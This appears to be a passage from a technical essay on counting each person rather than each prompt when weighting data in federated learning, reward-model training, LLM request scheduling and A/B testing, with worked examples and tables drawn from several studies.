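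Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on people's devices. Each device improves its copy of the model, and a server combines the copies. FedAvg, the standard method since 2017, weights each copy by the number of training examples on its device. If each device belongs to one person and each example is a prompt, FedAvg weights each person by their number of prompts, as the raw per-prompt sum does.

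A later method, q-FFL, gives more weight to devices that the model serves badly. If device k has nₖ examples and an average loss of Fₖ, the method in its usual form minimizes

Σₖ nₖ Fₖ^(q+1) / (q+1).

At q = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and a higher q puts more emphasis on devices with high losses. q-FFL averages each device's losses before applying the power, so unlike a concave per-prompt sum, it doesn't penalize variation within one person's record. But it keeps nₖ, so the frequency multiplier remains.

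To see the effect on the choice between Updates A and B, suppose a prompt's loss is 100 minus its utility. Update A then cuts the heavy user's average loss from 36 to 19, and Update B cuts each light user's from 84 to 36. With the example counts included, Update A wins at q = 1, the two tie at about q = 1.5, and Update B wins at q = 2. Without the counts, Update B wins at every q from zero upwards. How high q has to be for Update B to win depends on the usage log, as it does for ε in the concave per-prompt sum.

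### Grouping comparisons by prompt

Ouyang and colleagues corrected a similar imbalance between prompts that had different numbers of comparisons. Their contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. If every comparison had the same weight, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

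"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" grouped all the comparisons from one prompt in training and divided their combined loss by K(K − 1)/2, the number of pairs among K ranked responses, so that each prompt counted once. The purpose was to prevent overfitting. Comparisons from one ranking are closely related, and shuffling all the comparisons together made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Grouping them fixed this and improved the model's accuracy on new comparisons.

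OPPO's engineers made a similar choice when they averaged the ranking scores of the suggestions shown after each request, so that a request with three suggestions counts no more than a request with one. The reasoning in both cases would also apply to people, since one person's prompts are related to each other too. But neither correction groups prompts by person, so someone who sends 90 prompts still contributes 90 groups.

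### A reweighting that changed little

Counting each person once doesn't always change the answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined whether the ratings used to train language models reflect stable preferences. In the PRISM data, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

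They sorted the cases by likely cause and calculated the average difference between the two ratings twice, once counting each case equally and once as a per-person mean.

| Likely cause | Cases | Each case counts equally | Each person counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
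| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 34.96 | 33.17 |

The two averages differ by less than one point within each category and by 1.8 points across all cases. However, the overall average in the first column doesn't quite match its category averages. Weighting those by the number of cases gives about 34.6, which would reduce the overall difference to 1.4 points.

As the covariance formula implies, reweighting changes little when people contribute similar numbers of cases, and PRISM has no heavy users who could dominate the average. The sample is also small, with only 44 cases, and it is selected, because Ghafouri and colleagues left out every pair of ratings less than 15 points apart. A gap between two ratings measures inconsistency, so the comparison can't show whether reweighting would matter for welfare.

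Another reweighting in the same paper had a much larger effect. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harmfulness ratings on which Raj also tested PEBS, people who rated similar prompts more consistently also rated them as more harmful. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of raters averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half. If both halves had rated equally often, keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts.

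Here the weights were strongly related to the quantity being averaged. An operator who recalculates one metric by person and sees no change should still check the others, because they may change.

### Sharing a server between clients

Systems that run language models for many customers also have to decide whose requests to process first. Most process requests in order of arrival, so one customer who sends many requests at once delays everyone else. Many services limit how many requests each customer can send per minute, but the limit applies even when the server has spare capacity.

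Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running count of the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model has read and written for each client. In the tests, each input token adds 1 to the count and each output token adds 2, because output tokens take more work.

Whenever there is room for another request, the scheduler starts the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest count. The length of the answer isn't known in advance, so the client's count goes up as the model produces each token.

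A client who has been away for an hour has a low count, and without a further rule they could monopolize the server when they returned until they caught up. The scheduler therefore raises a returning client's count to at least the lowest count among waiting clients, so that no one can save up unused service.

The main guarantee covers any two clients who both have requests waiting throughout some period. The difference between the service they receive in that period can't exceed

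2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M),

where M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory at once. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the period. In the main test setup M was 10,000, so the limit was 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 52 requests with 256 tokens of input and 256 of output. Sheng and colleagues also prove that no scheduler can guarantee a difference less than half as large if it never interrupts a request and never holds one back while there is room for it.

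In one test, two clients sent 90 and 180 requests a minute, both exceeding their share of the server's capacity. The scheduler gave them equal service, whereas serving requests in order of arrival gave more to the client who sent more. In another test, three clients sent 15, 30 and 90 requests a minute. The scheduler promptly served all requests from the first two and gave the third all the remaining capacity, which was more than a third of the total.

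The most realistic test used ten minutes of traffic adapted from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. The service gap in the table is the sum of all clients' shortfalls. Each client's shortfall is measured against the best-served client or the client's own demand, whichever gives the smaller number.

| Scheduling rule | Average service gap | Tokens processed per second |
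|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 434 | 777 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 779 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 747 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 694 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 340 |

The new scheduler cut the gap by 42% without slowing the server down. The strictest limit cut it by much more, but only by rejecting so many requests that the server did less than half as much work. Each "client" in this test was one of the 27 language models on the site, not a person, so the test shows how the scheduler handles uneven demand but not how it would affect heavy and light users of one chatbot.

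Dividing capacity by client answers part of Briscoe's critique of sharing by flow, since clients can no longer get more of a busy server by opening more requests. But it doesn't account for past use, as he wanted. If one client has used the server all night and another arrives in the morning, the two get equal service from then on. Floyd and Allman found that sort of equality acceptable for internet users. Sheng and colleagues tested a version that drops the rule for returning clients and keeps a lifetime count of each client's use. It gave extra service to a client who had been mostly idle, which they treat as a fault. Someone who thinks priority should depend on the total service a person has received might consider that result fairer.

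### Who appears in a short test

Live tests of a new feature often last only a week or two. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* that such a test includes only people who use the product while it is running, and frequent users are more likely to do so.

Their example is a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light users, so heavy users would make up about two thirds of the sample although they are half of the population.

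Leaving light users out of the sample is a different problem from counting prompts. The users left out have no weight, but each person in the sample can still count equally. A longer test largely fixes the problem of missing users, but not the problem of counting prompts. Suppose heavy users send ten prompts on each day they visit and light users send one.

| Length of test | Heavy users' share of people in the test | Heavy users' share of prompts |
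|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 67% | 95% |
| 2 days | 57% | 95% |
| 7 days | 50% | 95% |

After a week nearly every light user has appeared, yet a per-prompt average still gives heavy users 95% of the weight.

The bias disappears quickly in this example because nobody visits less than about every other day. Many real websites have users who hardly ever visit. If a person visits with probability p each day, they appear in a test of k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which stays small for a long time when p is close to zero. Wang and colleagues show that the bias is then roughly

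true effect × f(0) / k,

where f(0) is the density of users whose chance of visiting is close to zero. Doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

The paper proposes estimating the bias from the test's own data. The analyst calculates the effect from all k days, recalculates it k times, leaving out a different day each time, and averages the recalculated results. The corrected estimate is k times the full result minus (k − 1) times that average. In simulations of a 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 and the corrected one was too low by 0.002. When the simulated feature also had a novelty effect that wore off with use, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. The paper says the corrected estimates were also closer to long-term results in several real datasets, but gives no figures.

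Even a perfect correction wouldn't give everyone equal influence. The correction estimates the average gain per person per day, counting days of absence as zero. If a feature improves every visit by one point, a daily visitor gains one point a day and the light users in the example gain half a point on average, so the true effect is 0.75. A one-day test gives an estimate of 1, because everyone in it visited that day. The correction brings the estimate down to 0.75, but a heavy user's visits still contribute twice as much to it as a light user's.

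*Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from Microsoft, studied a measure closer to the equal-person sum. The measure averages each person's results over the days they were active, then averages over people, so someone active on 14 days counts the same as someone active on one. But if the daily result is a total, such as revenue, a person who does more in a day still contributes more.

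The paper compares two ways of choosing the data for this measure. The open approach uses all the data from the test. The bounded approach follows each person for a fixed period, such as seven days from their first visit, and leaves out people who arrive too late to complete it. If a feature has the same effect on everyone at all times, both approaches give the right answer on average.

The open and bounded approaches can give different results when a feature works better at weekends. For a website with a stable population, the open approach remains unbiased in the paper's model, while the bounded approach can understate the effect slightly and has a variance more than 50% higher. For software that people install gradually, such as a browser, the open approach can be somewhat biased. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues report that this bias was small in practice and generally didn't change the decision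 to release a feature, so they use the open approach in most cases.

That is reassuring about the choice of observation period, but both approaches already count each person once, so an operator can't learn from the comparison whether switching from counting prompts to counting people would change a decision.

### The welfare of light users

None of these studies measured whether light users became better off. OPPO counted clicks on suggestions, and people can click on suggestions that turn out to be useless. The Virtual Token Counter divides up computing work, so a light user may get a quick reply that doesn't help. The Microsoft studies concern measures such as revenue per active day, and people who give up on a product stop supplying data.

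OPPO was probably the closest to being able to find out whether reweighting helped users. Its engineers had already grouped users by weekly and monthly activity, so they could have reported the new weight's effect on each group, counting each person once. They would also have needed to ask people whether the assistant had helped them, and to follow up with those who stopped opening it.
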